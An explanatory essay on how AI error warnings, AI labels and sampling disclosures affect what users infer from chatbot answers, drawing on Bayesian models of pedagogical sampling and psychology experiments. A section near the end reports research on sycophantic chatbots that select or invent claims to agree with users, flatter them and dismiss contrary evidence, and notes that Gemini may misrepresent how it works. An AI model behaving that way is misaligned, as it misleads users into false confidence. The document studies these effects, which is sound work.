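# Whether AI disclaimers and sampling disclosures change how users interpret outputs

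## What AI warnings and labels say, and what readers assume about an answer

Companies that offer AI chatbots and AI search summaries attach short notices to them. The most common is a single line near the answer saying that the system can make mistakes and that users should check anything important. Other notices identify a speaker or a text as AI, and a few describe how the system produces its output. Researchers in psychology, communication and human-computer interaction have studied how these notices affect people, mostly by asking how much they trust an answer or by observing whether they follow it. There is much less research on whether a notice changes what people take the answer to mean.

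Suppose a man who has just started on warfarin, a blood thinner that vitamin K counteracts, asks a chatbot which foods contain a lot of vitamin K. It lists kale, spinach and broccoli. All three do, but he will probably infer more than that. Because all three are green vegetables, he will assume that they are typical and that green vegetables are what he has to watch. He will also assume that the list is complete enough for his purpose, because he would expect the chatbot to mention any quite different food that belonged on it. That second assumption would be wrong, because natto, a Japanese dish of fermented soybeans, contains more vitamin K by weight than broccoli.

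Nothing in the answer states that the examples are typical or that the list is complete. The man infers both from an assumption about how the examples got there. He would be right to do so with a pharmacist, since a pharmacist who knows why he is asking picks the examples that will keep him out of trouble. The man is making the pedagogical assumption, which is a reader's belief that a source chose what to say and what to leave out in order to inform. He therefore takes three words to represent a whole category of food, and treats the omission of natto as evidence about natto.

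Whether the assumption fits a chatbot is less clear. Companies train chatbots to give answers that people find helpful, so some selection in the reader's favour probably does go on. But the list may also just reflect which foods writers most often mention together in the text that the system learned from, and in English text natto is seldom among them. A reader who believed this should go on thinking that kale is rich in vitamin K, while drawing no conclusion from what is missing. (Formal models of sampling make the difference exact.)

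### Four kinds of notice

An error warning is a general notice, attached to every answer, that what an AI system says may be inaccurate. If the man on warfarin takes it seriously, he will look up kale, spinach and broccoli and find that all three are rich in vitamin K. He will have followed the warning and still not know about natto, which the answer left out. A wary reader might count an omission as a kind of mistake, but the usual wording does not suggest that reading.

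An AI label identifies a text as AI-written or a speaker as an AI. It contains no information about accuracy, so whatever readers conclude from it must come from beliefs they already hold. A reader who thinks computers are thorough might assume that a list labeled as AI-written is more complete, while one who has read about chatbots inventing court cases might trust it less. The same label could therefore have opposite effects on two readers, which an average would hide.

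A sampling disclosure states how an answer or a set of examples was produced or picked. One for the vitamin K answer might read, "We drew these three foods at random from a table of foods high in vitamin K." Of the four notices, only this one concerns selection. It gives the man no reason to doubt the three foods, but it removes his reason to read anything into natto's absence, because a random draw of three will miss most of the table. Part of his inference still holds, because three green vegetables in three random draws suggest that the table contains many of them.

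A targeted warning is tied to a particular answer, passage or known type of failure. Google's chatbot, Gemini, offered something like this in 2024. A user could press a button under a response to have Google Search check its statements against web content. Statements turned green if the search found similar content and orange if it found content likely to differ. Like an error warning, this feature concerns accuracy, but it also shows the reader which statements to check. Google's colours applied only to statements already in the response, but a targeted warning could also cover omissions, which would serve part of the purpose of a sampling disclosure.

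### What companies and laws put in front of users

Nearly all the notices on the main products warn of errors. *Users Need to Know When They're Doing Factual Research*, an undated post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes ChatGPT's notice as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important information." OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* gives the same advice at more length and adds that the system may sound confident when it is wrong. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, which covers the AI summaries above its search results, says "AI responses may include mistakes" near the top and, further down, the blunter "AI Overviews can and will make mistakes." BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes a standing footnote in Gemini, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." A personal blog post, *Gemini Is AI and Can Make Mistakes*,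 reports that the notice reads the same as the post's title, which would combine an AI label with an error warning. Companies revise these notices often, so both reports may have been accurate when written.

Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* advises users not to rely on Claude "as a singular source of truth" and attributes wrong answers to "an attempt to be a helpful assistant". Anthropic thus admits that Claude makes errors but does not challenge the pedagogical assumption, because readers are still told that the system was trying to help them.

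People have complained about the wording for years. In 2023 every ChatGPT page carried the line "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, called it clearly inadequate after a lawyer had submitted to a court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and he mocked up a targeted warning tied to one particular request. The forum post's author has a different complaint about the present line, having watched ChatGPT describe a political event correctly and then confuse it with another one a few minutes later. In the author's view, the notice suggests isolated slips, whereas the system kept filling gaps with plausible assumptions. This is one user's experience and doesn't measure how people in general read the line, but it shows that "can make mistakes" leaves readers to guess what kind of mistake to expect.

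Sampling disclosures are hard to find. The closest example is a passage in OpenAI's privacy policy, archived by ConductAtlas, where the company explains that ChatGPT predicts the most likely next words and that these may not be the most accurate. Few people will read the policy while asking ChatGPT a question, and the passage covers only the choice of words, so readers would have to infer how this affects the choice of examples. They could ask the chatbot how it chose them, but Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* cautions that Gemini "can misrepresent how it works". A disclosure that the system writes about itself may therefore be false, and a trustworthy one has to come from someone who knows the process.

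It also matters whether people see the notice. Google has said that AI Overviews will tell people when they should seek expert advice or verify what they read. But Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that no such disclaimer appeared when users were first shown medical advice. Even a notice that people read may not help them. Microsoft's design guidance *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* presents Gemini's disclaimer as a way to reduce overreliance, but adds that such measures "can backfire" and that designers should test them on their own users.

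The law mostly requires AI labels. In the European Union, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley says that chatbot providers must tell users they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious from the context. Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and McCann FitzGerald's *One Month to Go* (2026) explains that this duty starts on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August. According to the compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki, organisations that publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. California's SB 243,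 which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to make clear that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled. They must also repeat this to known minors at least every three hours by default, and disclose that such chatbots may not suit some minors. China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. None of these provisions requires a company to say that an answer may be wrong, or how the system picked its examples.

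Companies may use error warnings partly to limit their liability. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) consider that protection limited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle wrong answers from AI. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its website's chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

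### What a study can measure

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things that studies often conflate: skepticism, verification and reliance. Their definitions are useful for the experiments on notices. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. It can come from the answer itself, as when the man on warfarin notices that the list conflicts with something his doctor said, or from the type of question, as when he knows that chatbots are unreliable on medical questions. Verification is checking the answer against another source, successfully or not. If he looks up only kale, he has still verified something, even though he misses the problem. Reliance is letting the answer affect his decision, and overreliance is doing so when the answer is wrong.

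A person can do any of these without the others. The man may suspect that the list needs checking and use it anyway, because he is in a supermarket and wants to go home. He may reject the answer without checking any of it. Often he will not consider whether the answer is true. Blanchard and colleagues point to research suggesting that people in cooperative conversation seldom assess the truth of a statement unless something prompts them to.

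Many experiments measure none of the three. Participants see a chatbot's answer, with or without a notice, and rate how trustworthy the chatbot seems on a scale from one to seven. The rating records an attitude towards the source, but doesn't show whether someone would check a dose or copy the answer straight into an email. Reports of satisfaction and confidence have the same weakness. Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment on choosing a car in which people found an AI search tool more satisfying to use even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

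The pedagogical assumption is separate, and a trust rating would not measure it either. The man could think the chatbot rather unreliable and still assume that the list was an attempt to cover what he needed. To measure the assumption, an experimenter would have to ask about things the answer left out, such as how much vitamin K he now expects to find in natto, and then see whether a notice changes his reply. No published experiment appears to have done this with the notices on real chatbots. There is much more evidence on trust and reliance, but it bears on the question only indirectly.

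After reading a notice, a reader may lower his confidence by about as much as the system's real reliability and selection warrant, leave it unchanged, or overcorrect by lowering it too much. Accuracy and selection are separate matters, so the same reader can respond differently to each. After an error warning, the man might overcorrect by doubting that kale contains much vitamin K, yet still treat the list as complete.

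A general warning can make readers overcorrect. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, eight right and two wrong, and a reader who accepts all ten makes eight good decisions. An error warning then persuades the reader to reject two. If those are the two wrong answers, all ten decisions are good. But the warning applies equally to every answer, so a reader with no other clue rejects two at random, which on average removes 1.6 right answers and 0.4 wrong ones. That leaves 6.8 good decisions, down from eight. Rejecting at random helps only if acting on a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true of advice about warfarin but not of a film recommendation. Checking the answers avoids this problem if it identifies the wrong ones and does not take too long. Researchers cannot distinguish appropriate caution from overcorrection in an experiment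 that uses only wrong answers, because every rejection looks like an improvement.

### Statistical terms

A preregistration is a public, dated record in which researchers state their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it hard for them to run many comparisons and report only the favorable one.

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in units of the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's average:

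d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

If people who saw no warning rate a chatbot at 5.0 out of 7 on average, people who saw one rate it at 4.7, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then the effect size d is 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25. This is a small effect by a rough convention that counts 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw no warning will give the higher rating about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

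Cohen's f, like d, measures the size of an effect, but it works for any number of groups. It is the spread of the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. With two groups of equal size, f is half of d, so the example above has an f of 0.125, and a reader who mistakes f for d will think the effect is half its actual size. The conventional benchmarks for small, medium and large values of f are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40.

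A result is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. In a big enough sample even a trivial difference is significant, so some researchers also decide in advance on the smallest effect size that would matter to them. If they set it at an f of 0.15, which means a drop of 0.36 points on the scale above, the drop of 0.3 would be too small to matter even if it were significant. A study that finds no significant effect may have had too few participants to detect one. But if the whole range of effects compatible with its data lies below that smallest effect size, the researchers can conclude that any effect the warning had was too small to matter by their own standard.

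## What a label should change, according to models of inference

An experimenter who finds that a label barely changed people's judgments needs to know how much it should have changed them. Bayesian models of inference provide a standard by calculating what a reasonable person should believe after seeing evidence, given their prior beliefs and how they think the evidence reached them. Two rational readers with the same prior beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same three examples if they disagree about how the source picked them.

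Bayes' theorem combines these ingredients:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data, for instance the examples in an answer. The prior, P(h), is how probable the reader thought the hypothesis was before seeing the data. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of receiving exactly those data if the hypothesis is true. The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ that the reader is considering and makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. The likelihood depends on how the reader assumes the data were sampled, so a sampling disclosure should affect this term.

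### Three ways of picking the same examples

In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) describe the three main assumptions a learner can make about how a source chooses examples. Under weak sampling, the source picks an object without regard to the concept and then reports whether it fits. Someone teaching the word "cat" might point at a random object in the room, such as a desk, and say that it is not a cat. If the room holds n objects, the likelihood of picking any one of them is 1/n whatever "cat" means, so the learner gets information only from being told whether the object is a cat. Under strong sampling, the source draws at random from the things that the concept covers. The likelihood of drawing any one of them is 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of things that fit hypothesis h, so each example that fits both a narrow and a broad hypothesis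 favors the narrow one.

Under pedagogical sampling, the source picks the examples that will best lead the learner to the concept. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues) illustrates how this differs from random sampling with two sets of even numbers, (2, 2, 2) and (2, 18, 202). A random draw with replacement is equally likely to produce either set. A teacher would choose the second, because a learner who saw the first would probably think the concept was "the number 2".

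These assumptions matter most for what an answer leaves out. Suppose an assistant correctly names three side effects of a drug, but the reader is worried about a serious fourth one. Before reading the answer, she thought there was a 50% chance that the drug causes it. (The numbers in this example are invented, not findings from a study.) An accurate answer will never include the fourth effect if the drug doesn't cause it, so what she should conclude depends on q, the probability that the source would leave the effect out if it were real. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the drug causes the effect, given that the answer doesn't mention it, is q / (1 + q).

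| How the source picked the three effects | q | Chance that the fourth exists |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfully, with occasional lapses | 5% | 4.8% |
| At random from the drug's true side effects | 25% | 20% |
| In a way unrelated to whether the fourth is real | 100% | 50% |

The 25% arises because three symptoms drawn at random from four will leave out any given one a quarter of the time. The last row covers weak sampling, as when someone picks three symptoms from a medical dictionary, looks them up and finds that the drug causes all three. Nobody looked up the fourth symptom, so the reader can't infer from its absence whether the drug causes it.

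A reader who assumed that the assistant was being helpful, and who then fully believes a label saying "drawn at random from the true side effects", should raise her probability that the fourth effect exists from 4.8% to 20%. She should still think that it probably doesn't exist. If she only half believes the label, her q is 15%, the average of 5% and 25%, and her probability should rise to 13%.

### The teacher and the learner

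The 5% was an assumption, but a model can also derive how often a helpful source would omit something. Shafto and Goodman proposed such a model in 2008, and Shafto and Goodman's later paper with Griffiths gives it in full. It consists of one equation for a teacher and one for a learner:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) P(h′)

In the first equation, h is the concept the teacher wants to teach and d is a set of examples the teacher could give. P_learner(h | d) is how strongly the learner would believe the right concept after seeing those examples, and P_teacher(d | h) is the probability that the teacher gives them. ∝ means "proportional to", so the teacher's probabilities must be scaled to add up to one. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the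 examples that are true of the concept, and at very large α the teacher always picks the best ones. At α = 1, the value Shafto and colleagues use throughout, the teacher picks examples in proportion to how well they work. The second equation is Bayes' theorem again, with P(h) as the learner's prior and the teacher's choices as the likelihood.

Each equation depends on the solution to the other. The usual method starts with a learner who assumes random sampling, then alternates between the two equations until the answers stop changing. In the drug example, suppose the teacher has to name exactly three effects. If the drug has four, there are four possible answers, and one of them leaves out the serious effect. A learner who assumes a random draw would give the serious effect a 20% chance after hearing that answer, and would be certain of it after hearing any of the others. The teacher therefore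 weights the four answers 0.2, 1, 1 and 1, which gives the misleading one a probability of 0.2 / 3.2, or 6.25%. A learner who expects this teacher and hears the misleading answer gives the serious effect a 5.9% chance. After another round the teacher omits the effect only 1.9% of the time, and with more rounds the figure shrinks towards zero.

So an omission rate of 5% roughly fits a source that considers the learner's reaction only once, which may be enough to count as teaching. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) trained one neural network to pick examples for another, and found that a single round of considering the learner's reaction produced teaching strategies that people could understand. People also don't need to work through the recursion consciously. Shafto and colleagues present their equations as a description of the result of good reasoning,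 and a simpler habit might produce the same result.

The recursion also makes the pedagogical assumption riskier. The more a reader assumes the source has thought about her, the closer she comes to treating an omission as proof, and the more the assumption will mislead her if it is false. Conversely, a reader who doesn't know that the source is helping her loses some of the benefit. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, note that people given helpful examples learned less from them when told that the examples were random.

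### Believing a label only in part

People seldom believe a label completely, and partial belief can have little effect. An example based on the number task in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* shows why. Someone gives 20, 50 and 80 as examples of a rule about the numbers from 1 to 100, and the reader is deciding between "multiples of ten" and "even numbers". There are ten multiples of ten and fifty even numbers. If the examples were drawn at random from the numbers that fit the rule (strong sampling), each is five times as probable under "multiples of ten", so the three together favour that rule by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to 1. If the numbers were chosen without regard to the rule (weak sampling), the odds stay at 1 to 1.

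If a label says that the three numbers were picked at random and happened to fit, a reader who gives this 90% credence and strong sampling 10% should still favour "multiples of ten" by 59 to 1. Three numbers picked at random from the hundred would all be multiples of ten only once in a thousand times, so the examples are strong evidence against the label. If she started at even odds, her confidence in "multiples of ten" falls from 99.2% to 98.3%. A rating scale would probably miss so small a drop, and an experimenter might conclude that she had ignored the label.

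The result depends on what exactly she doubts. In the calculation above, either all three numbers came from the rule or none did. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling assumptions in inductive generalization*, instead treat weak and strong sampling as two ends of a scale, and their model applies the doubt to each example separately:

P(x | h) = (1 − θ) / |X| + θ / |h|

This is the probability of seeing an example x that fits the hypothesis h (it is zero if x doesn't fit). |X| is the number of all possible items, and θ is the chance that any one example came from the concept itself. Navarro and colleagues motivate it with a drinker who tries four Australian beers, two of them the same brand, all at about 4.5% alcohol. The four are hardly independent, so it would be more sensible to count them as one or two samples than to conclude that all beer is about that strong. With θ at 0.1, the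 odds for "multiples of ten" are only about 5 to 1, or 84% confidence if both hypotheses started out equally likely.

Being 90% sure that the items were random can therefore correspond to 98% or 84%, depending on whether the reader doubts the whole set or each item separately. An experimenter must establish which kind of doubt readers had before concluding that they responded too weakly to a label.

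Even a user who fully believes a label may not change their judgment much. In another of Navarro and colleagues' illustrations, a learner knows that Singapore and Cairns are in the tropics and has to judge whether Brisbane is too. Given ten candidate regions, the learner should put the probability at 80% under weak sampling and 75% under strong sampling. Navarro and colleagues also point out that, in a single set of judgments, a learner who assumes strong sampling looks much like one who expected a small region from the start. Researchers need judgments across several sets of examples to tell the two apart.

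### What "sampled" means for a language model

In all these models, the reader knows what was random. With a chatbot this is hard to convey. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, at random from candidates with different probabilities. A company could therefore truthfully say that it "sampled" an answer, and a reader could take this to mean that the three side effects were drawn at random from the full list. But the probabilities come from training, much of which aims at answers that people find useful, so a sampled answer will probably still favor the side effects that are useful to mention.

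There is a formal version of this argument. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on coordination between AI agents, summarises work by Nguyen on what he calls a bounded pragmatic speaker:

S(u | z, c) ∝ S_base(u | z, c) × L(z | u, c)

Here u is something the speaker could say, z is the intended meaning and c is the context. S_base is how likely an ordinary speaker is to say u, and L is how well a listener would recover the meaning from it. The formula resembles the teacher equation but adds a term for what people ordinarily say. According to *CRAFT*, Nguyen showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a chatbot on people's reactions to its answers, is equivalent to approximating such a speaker, with a learned reward function replacing the listener. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes an earlier version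 of the idea more cautiously, as a proposal that this training equips models to anticipate a listener's interpretation.

If Nguyen is right, some pedagogical selection occurs even though the chatbot draws every word at random. But a reward function predicts which answers people will approve of, not what they will learn, and people can approve of an answer that leaves them with a false belief. The equivalence doesn't determine whether such training would make a chatbot more likely to mention a frightening side effect, because people value thoroughness, or less likely, because they prefer reassurance.

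A company also cannot get a random draw just by asking the chatbot for one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when the prompt called for every option to be equally likely, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) finds that samples also shift from what is statistically likely towards what is ideal. If a chatbot writes "here are three examples chosen at random", the statement is therefore probably false. A separate program would have to make the draw for the disclosure to be true.

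### How large the discount should be

For a reader interpreting an omission, whether the process counts as random matters less than q, the rate at which the system omits things of this kind when they are real. Someone could measure q by asking the chatbot about a few hundred drugs with known serious side effects and counting the omissions. If q is 5%, a reader who sees the word "sampled" and raises her estimate that an omitted side effect is real to 20% has overcorrected. If q is 60%, 20% is too low, and her estimate should be 37.5%.

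A full discount, back to 50%, is right only if the assistant would have given the same answer whether or not the fourth effect was real. That could easily happen if the assistant always names the three most common effects, since it would never mention a rare one, however dangerous. The same assistant might be quite reliable when a user asks specifically about dangerous effects, and a full discount would then ignore good evidence. So the same label on every answer can't give the right discount for each. A label with the omission rate for that type of question would be better than one that only reads "sampled".

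The other notices can also change the result of this calculation, but only through how the reader interprets them. If she takes "can make mistakes" to include omissions and raises her q from 5% to 10%, her estimate should rise from 4.8% to 9.1%. If she takes it to cover only false statements, her estimate should stay at 4.8%.

How much a change in belief matters depends on the decision. Suppose missing a serious side effect would be ten times as bad as the trouble of reading the leaflet in the box. She should then read the leaflet whenever the chance of a fourth effect is above 10%. The half-believed label raises her estimate from 4.8% to 13%, so she should now read it. A rise from 20% to 50% would not change what she should do, because both figures are above 10%.

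A reader who can't tell how helpful a source is has some reason to assume too little help rather than too much. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) models a robot that has to work out what a person wants from the person's demonstrations. The robot does best when it correctly assumes that the person is teaching, and worst when it assumes teaching but the person is simply doing the task. A robot that takes the demonstrations literally falls in between in both cases. In experiments with real people, the literal robot did better than the one that assumed teaching, and the suggested explanation is that people who are supposed to be teaching sometimes aren't. The argument concerns robots and simple tasks, and "literal" here means taking behaviour at face value, not treating it as uninformative. But a reader who assumes that a chatbot thought carefully about what to leave out is taking the same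 kind of risk.

### A user who knows that the chatbot flatters

The sources considered so far have been either helpful or indifferent, whereas a sycophantic chatbot selects what to say so that it agrees with the user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ask whether knowing this would protect an ideal reasoner from delusional spiralling, in which a user becomes dangerously confident in an outlandish belief over a long series of exchanges with a chatbot. Batista and Griffiths analyse a related case in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), where examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis make a rational user more confident without bringing her closer to the truth.

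In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a user is trying to decide between two possibilities, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. The first is true, and she begins at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random according to her current beliefs. If she thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of cases.
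2. The bot privately obtains two facts about the question. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot chooses one thing to report.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' theorem, using her own assumptions about how the bot chose.

At the third step, an impartial bot picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot makes whatever claim will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she just expressed, true or not. In each round, the bot is sycophantic with probability π and otherwise impartial. It has no view of its own about vaccines and isn't trying to lead her to a particular conclusion. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that puts π at 50% to 70% across a range of leading AI models.

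They ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. A naive user, who takes the bot to be impartial, treats every report as evidence at odds of 3 to 2. She needs twelve more reports on the false side than on the true side to reach 99% confidence, and by simple arithmetic an impartial bot will produce such a lead less than 1% of the time. With a bot that is always sycophantic, the rate is 50%, because the bot only echoes her and she becomes certain of whichever answer she happened to lean toward at the start.

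Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first restricts the bot to true facts but lets it choose among them. The second informs the user, which they compare to journalism, public service messages or compulsory warnings on AI products. The informed user knows exactly how both strategies work, but she doesn't know π. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and learns about π and vaccines together as the conversation goes on.

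| User | What the sycophantic bot may say | False certainty, compared with an impartial bot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Anything | Higher at every π from 0.1, reaching 50% at π = 1 |
| Naive | Only true facts | Lower than in the row above, but still higher from π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Anything | Much lower than for the naive user, but higher for π from 0.1 to 0.5; declines from 0.6 |
| Informed | Only true facts | Lower than for the naive user, but higher from π = 0.2 |

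True facts can reliably mislead. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial bot will report a fact on her side 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot can report one whenever at least one of its two facts is on her side, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). The naive user hears mostly true facts that agree with her, and she gives every report full weight.

The informed user gives agreement less weight. Suppose she has worked out that half of the replies are flattery and that the bot is free to invent things. Under the settings above, the bot would agree with her opinion 80% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. Agreement would then favor her opinion by odds of only 8 to 7, whereas the naive user would count it as 3 to 2. But a disagreeing reply can only come from the impartial strategy, so it still counts 3 to 2 against her opinion. A user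 who responded to a warning by discounting everything the bot said would overcorrect, because she would also discount the replies that contradicted her.

Knowing this doesn't fully protect her, because 8 to 7 is still evidence and she is right to count it. In some conversations the early facts happen to point the wrong way. She voices the false opinion, the bot agrees, and she can't tell whether that reply was flattery or an honest report. When π is high, the bot agrees so consistently that she soon notices and stops learning from it, but at moderate values it is honest often enough that she keeps listening. A bot limited to true facts misleads her more than one that invents them, and Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truth is harder to detect. They compare her to a judge who knows exactly how a prosecutor selects evidence but can still convict more often because of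 it.

But the remaining danger to the informed user is small. A general result in probability is that a reasoner who starts at even odds and has a correct picture of the source can wrongly reach 99% confidence in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the values of π that she thought possible. This limit doesn't apply to the naive user, because her picture of the source is wrong. With 10,000 runs per setting, even a tiny increase over the baseline is statistically significant, and Chandra and colleagues say that in some cases the two remedies leave only small increases. They argue that small increases matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

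Chandra and colleagues describe the ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, but that holds only within the model. The simulated user has no source of information except the bot. A real user can ask a doctor or close the app, and may have begun with a much firmer belief in the truth, which also lowers the rate of false certainty in the simulation. On the other hand, the informed user in the simulation knows both strategies in full and how reliable each fact is, and makes no arithmetic mistakes, which are advantages nobody gets from a notice. The simulation shows that a person who spirals despite a warning need not have reasoned badly. It can't predict how many people would spiral, or whether a one-line warning would give them anything like the informed user's knowledge.

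In real conversations, chatbots can flatter the user as well as select facts, and the simulation leaves out the flattery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the chatbots it studied ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. Chandra and colleagues also mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. In other research they cite, some people who noticed the flattery became more skeptical, while others didn't mind it. One said that the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way." The simulated user only wants to know whether vaccines are safe, so she has no reason to react like that.

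## Experiments that tell learners how examples were chosen

An ideal reasoner should draw different conclusions from the same examples depending on how they were chosen. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people do the same, using rectangles, lines, sticks and imaginary birds. None of these experiments involves a chatbot, but they are the most direct tests of whether a statement about selection changes what people infer, because an experimenter can show two groups the same examples and tell each group something different about how they were chosen.

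### The rectangle game

In the rectangle game, a teacher sees a rectangle on a square board, and a learner has to work out where it is from a few points. A green circle marks a point inside the rectangle and a red cross marks a point outside it. Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play the game and focused on the rounds with two points. Two points inside the rectangle fit a huge number of rectangles, so a learner can't narrow them down much without assuming something about who picked the points and why.

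Eighteen of the students began as teachers. They saw rectangles on a computer, and their task was to click on points that would help someone else find each one. They favoured the corners, which held 87% of their inside points after an adjustment for area, compared with half for random clicking. Of their outside points, 97% were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle, compared with a third for random clicking.

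These students then became learners, and another 26 took part only as learners. The experimenters told both groups that a teacher had chosen the points to help them, but a computer had generated the points from a few set patterns. The learners still interpreted the points as if someone had chosen them to be helpful. They tended to draw a rectangle with its corners at the two points they were shown inside it, or with an edge close to a point they were shown outside it.

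The remaining 29 students clicked on two points of their own and found out whether each was inside. Their rectangles showed neither pattern reliably. This is reasonable, because someone who doesn't know where the rectangle is has no reason to think that the point they click marks a corner. The game shows that people draw the inferences that the pedagogical assumption supports. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the statement, because the comparison changed both what the learners believed about the points and who picked them.

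A better test would give learners points chosen to be helpful but tell them that the points were random. Ouyang and Frank cite the 2014 paper by Shafto and colleagues for a result like this, but that paper's rectangle game did not include such a group. The closest match is the paper's second experiment, which was about line lengths and measured how widely people generalised, not how well they learned.

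### True and false statements about the same lines

For the second experiment, Shafto and colleagues made 27 cards, each showing a "widget", a box with a line in it. The lines were between 8 and 22 millimetres long, and most were close to the average of 14.5. Twenty-eight students looked at all the cards and chose three to teach somebody else how long the lines on widgets tend to be. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, a combination that a random draw of three cards would produce less than a fifth of the time.

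Another 84 people each saw three of the widgets. Some saw a set that one of the teachers had chosen, and others saw a random set. The experimenters told some people that an earlier participant had looked at all the widgets and picked these three "specifically to teach somebody" about the line lengths. They told the rest that the widgets "were sampled at random". The explanation was true for only half of the groups. Everyone then rated how likely nine new lines, from 1 to 28 millimetres long, were to be widgets.

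| Who really picked the lines | What the learner heard | How widely the learner generalised |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher | Random | Most widely |
| Nobody (random) | Random | Second |
| A teacher | A teacher chose them | Third |
| Nobody (random) | A teacher chose them | Least widely |

People who were told the lines were random generalised more widely, whether the lines they saw were random or chosen by a teacher, so the statement itself had an effect. This makes sense because a teacher shows the extremes, so a line much longer than the longest example is probably not a widget, whereas a random draw will often miss the extremes.

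The published statistics convert to a Cohen's f of about 0.37 for the statement about how the lines were chosen and 0.28 for their real source. So a short paragraph of instructions seems to have mattered at least as much as the actual selection. Three lines are too few to expose a false statement, and people apparently believed the experimenters.

People who saw random lines but thought a teacher had chosen them treated the shortest and longest as limits, although those lengths were accidental. The man on warfarin makes the same mistake when he takes three green vegetables as a guide to everything he has to watch. People who saw teacher-chosen lines but were told they were random could make the opposite error, because they had no reason to treat the shortest and longest as deliberate markers. The false disclosure hid useful information that the teacher had provided.

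No one in the experiment saw the lines without an explanation, so the results don't show whether the word "random" weakened an assumption people would otherwise have made or the story about a teacher created one. This matters for chatbot notices because a sampling disclosure can only weaken the pedagogical assumption if users already hold it.

### Examples that are missing

Telling people how examples were selected can also change what they infer from the kinds of examples they don't see. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, asked students to imagine they were scientists on an unexplored island, trying to find out which animals had "plaxium blood". The students opened 20 boxes on a screen, each containing a small bird with plaxium blood. Some had been told that the team had time and money to sample only small birds, and others that it kept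 only animals that passed a screening test for plaxium blood. All the students then judged whether other animals, including an owl, an ostrich, a mouse and a lizard, also had plaxium blood.

None of the 20 boxes contained a lizard, but what this implies depends on how the team chose the animals. If the team collected only small birds, there would be no lizards whatever kind of blood lizards have. If the team kept any animal with plaxium blood, a lizard could have turned up, so the absence of lizards suggests that they don't have it. In all four experiments in the paper, people accordingly generalised less widely after hearing about the screening test.

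Neither story mentions a teacher or an intention to help, so people can use a plain rule about what got into a sample. This is encouraging for sampling disclosures because a company could state such a rule without claiming that the chatbot has intentions. For instance, a notice might say that an answer covers only foods sold in British supermarkets. The man on warfarin would then have no reason to infer anything from the absence of natto.

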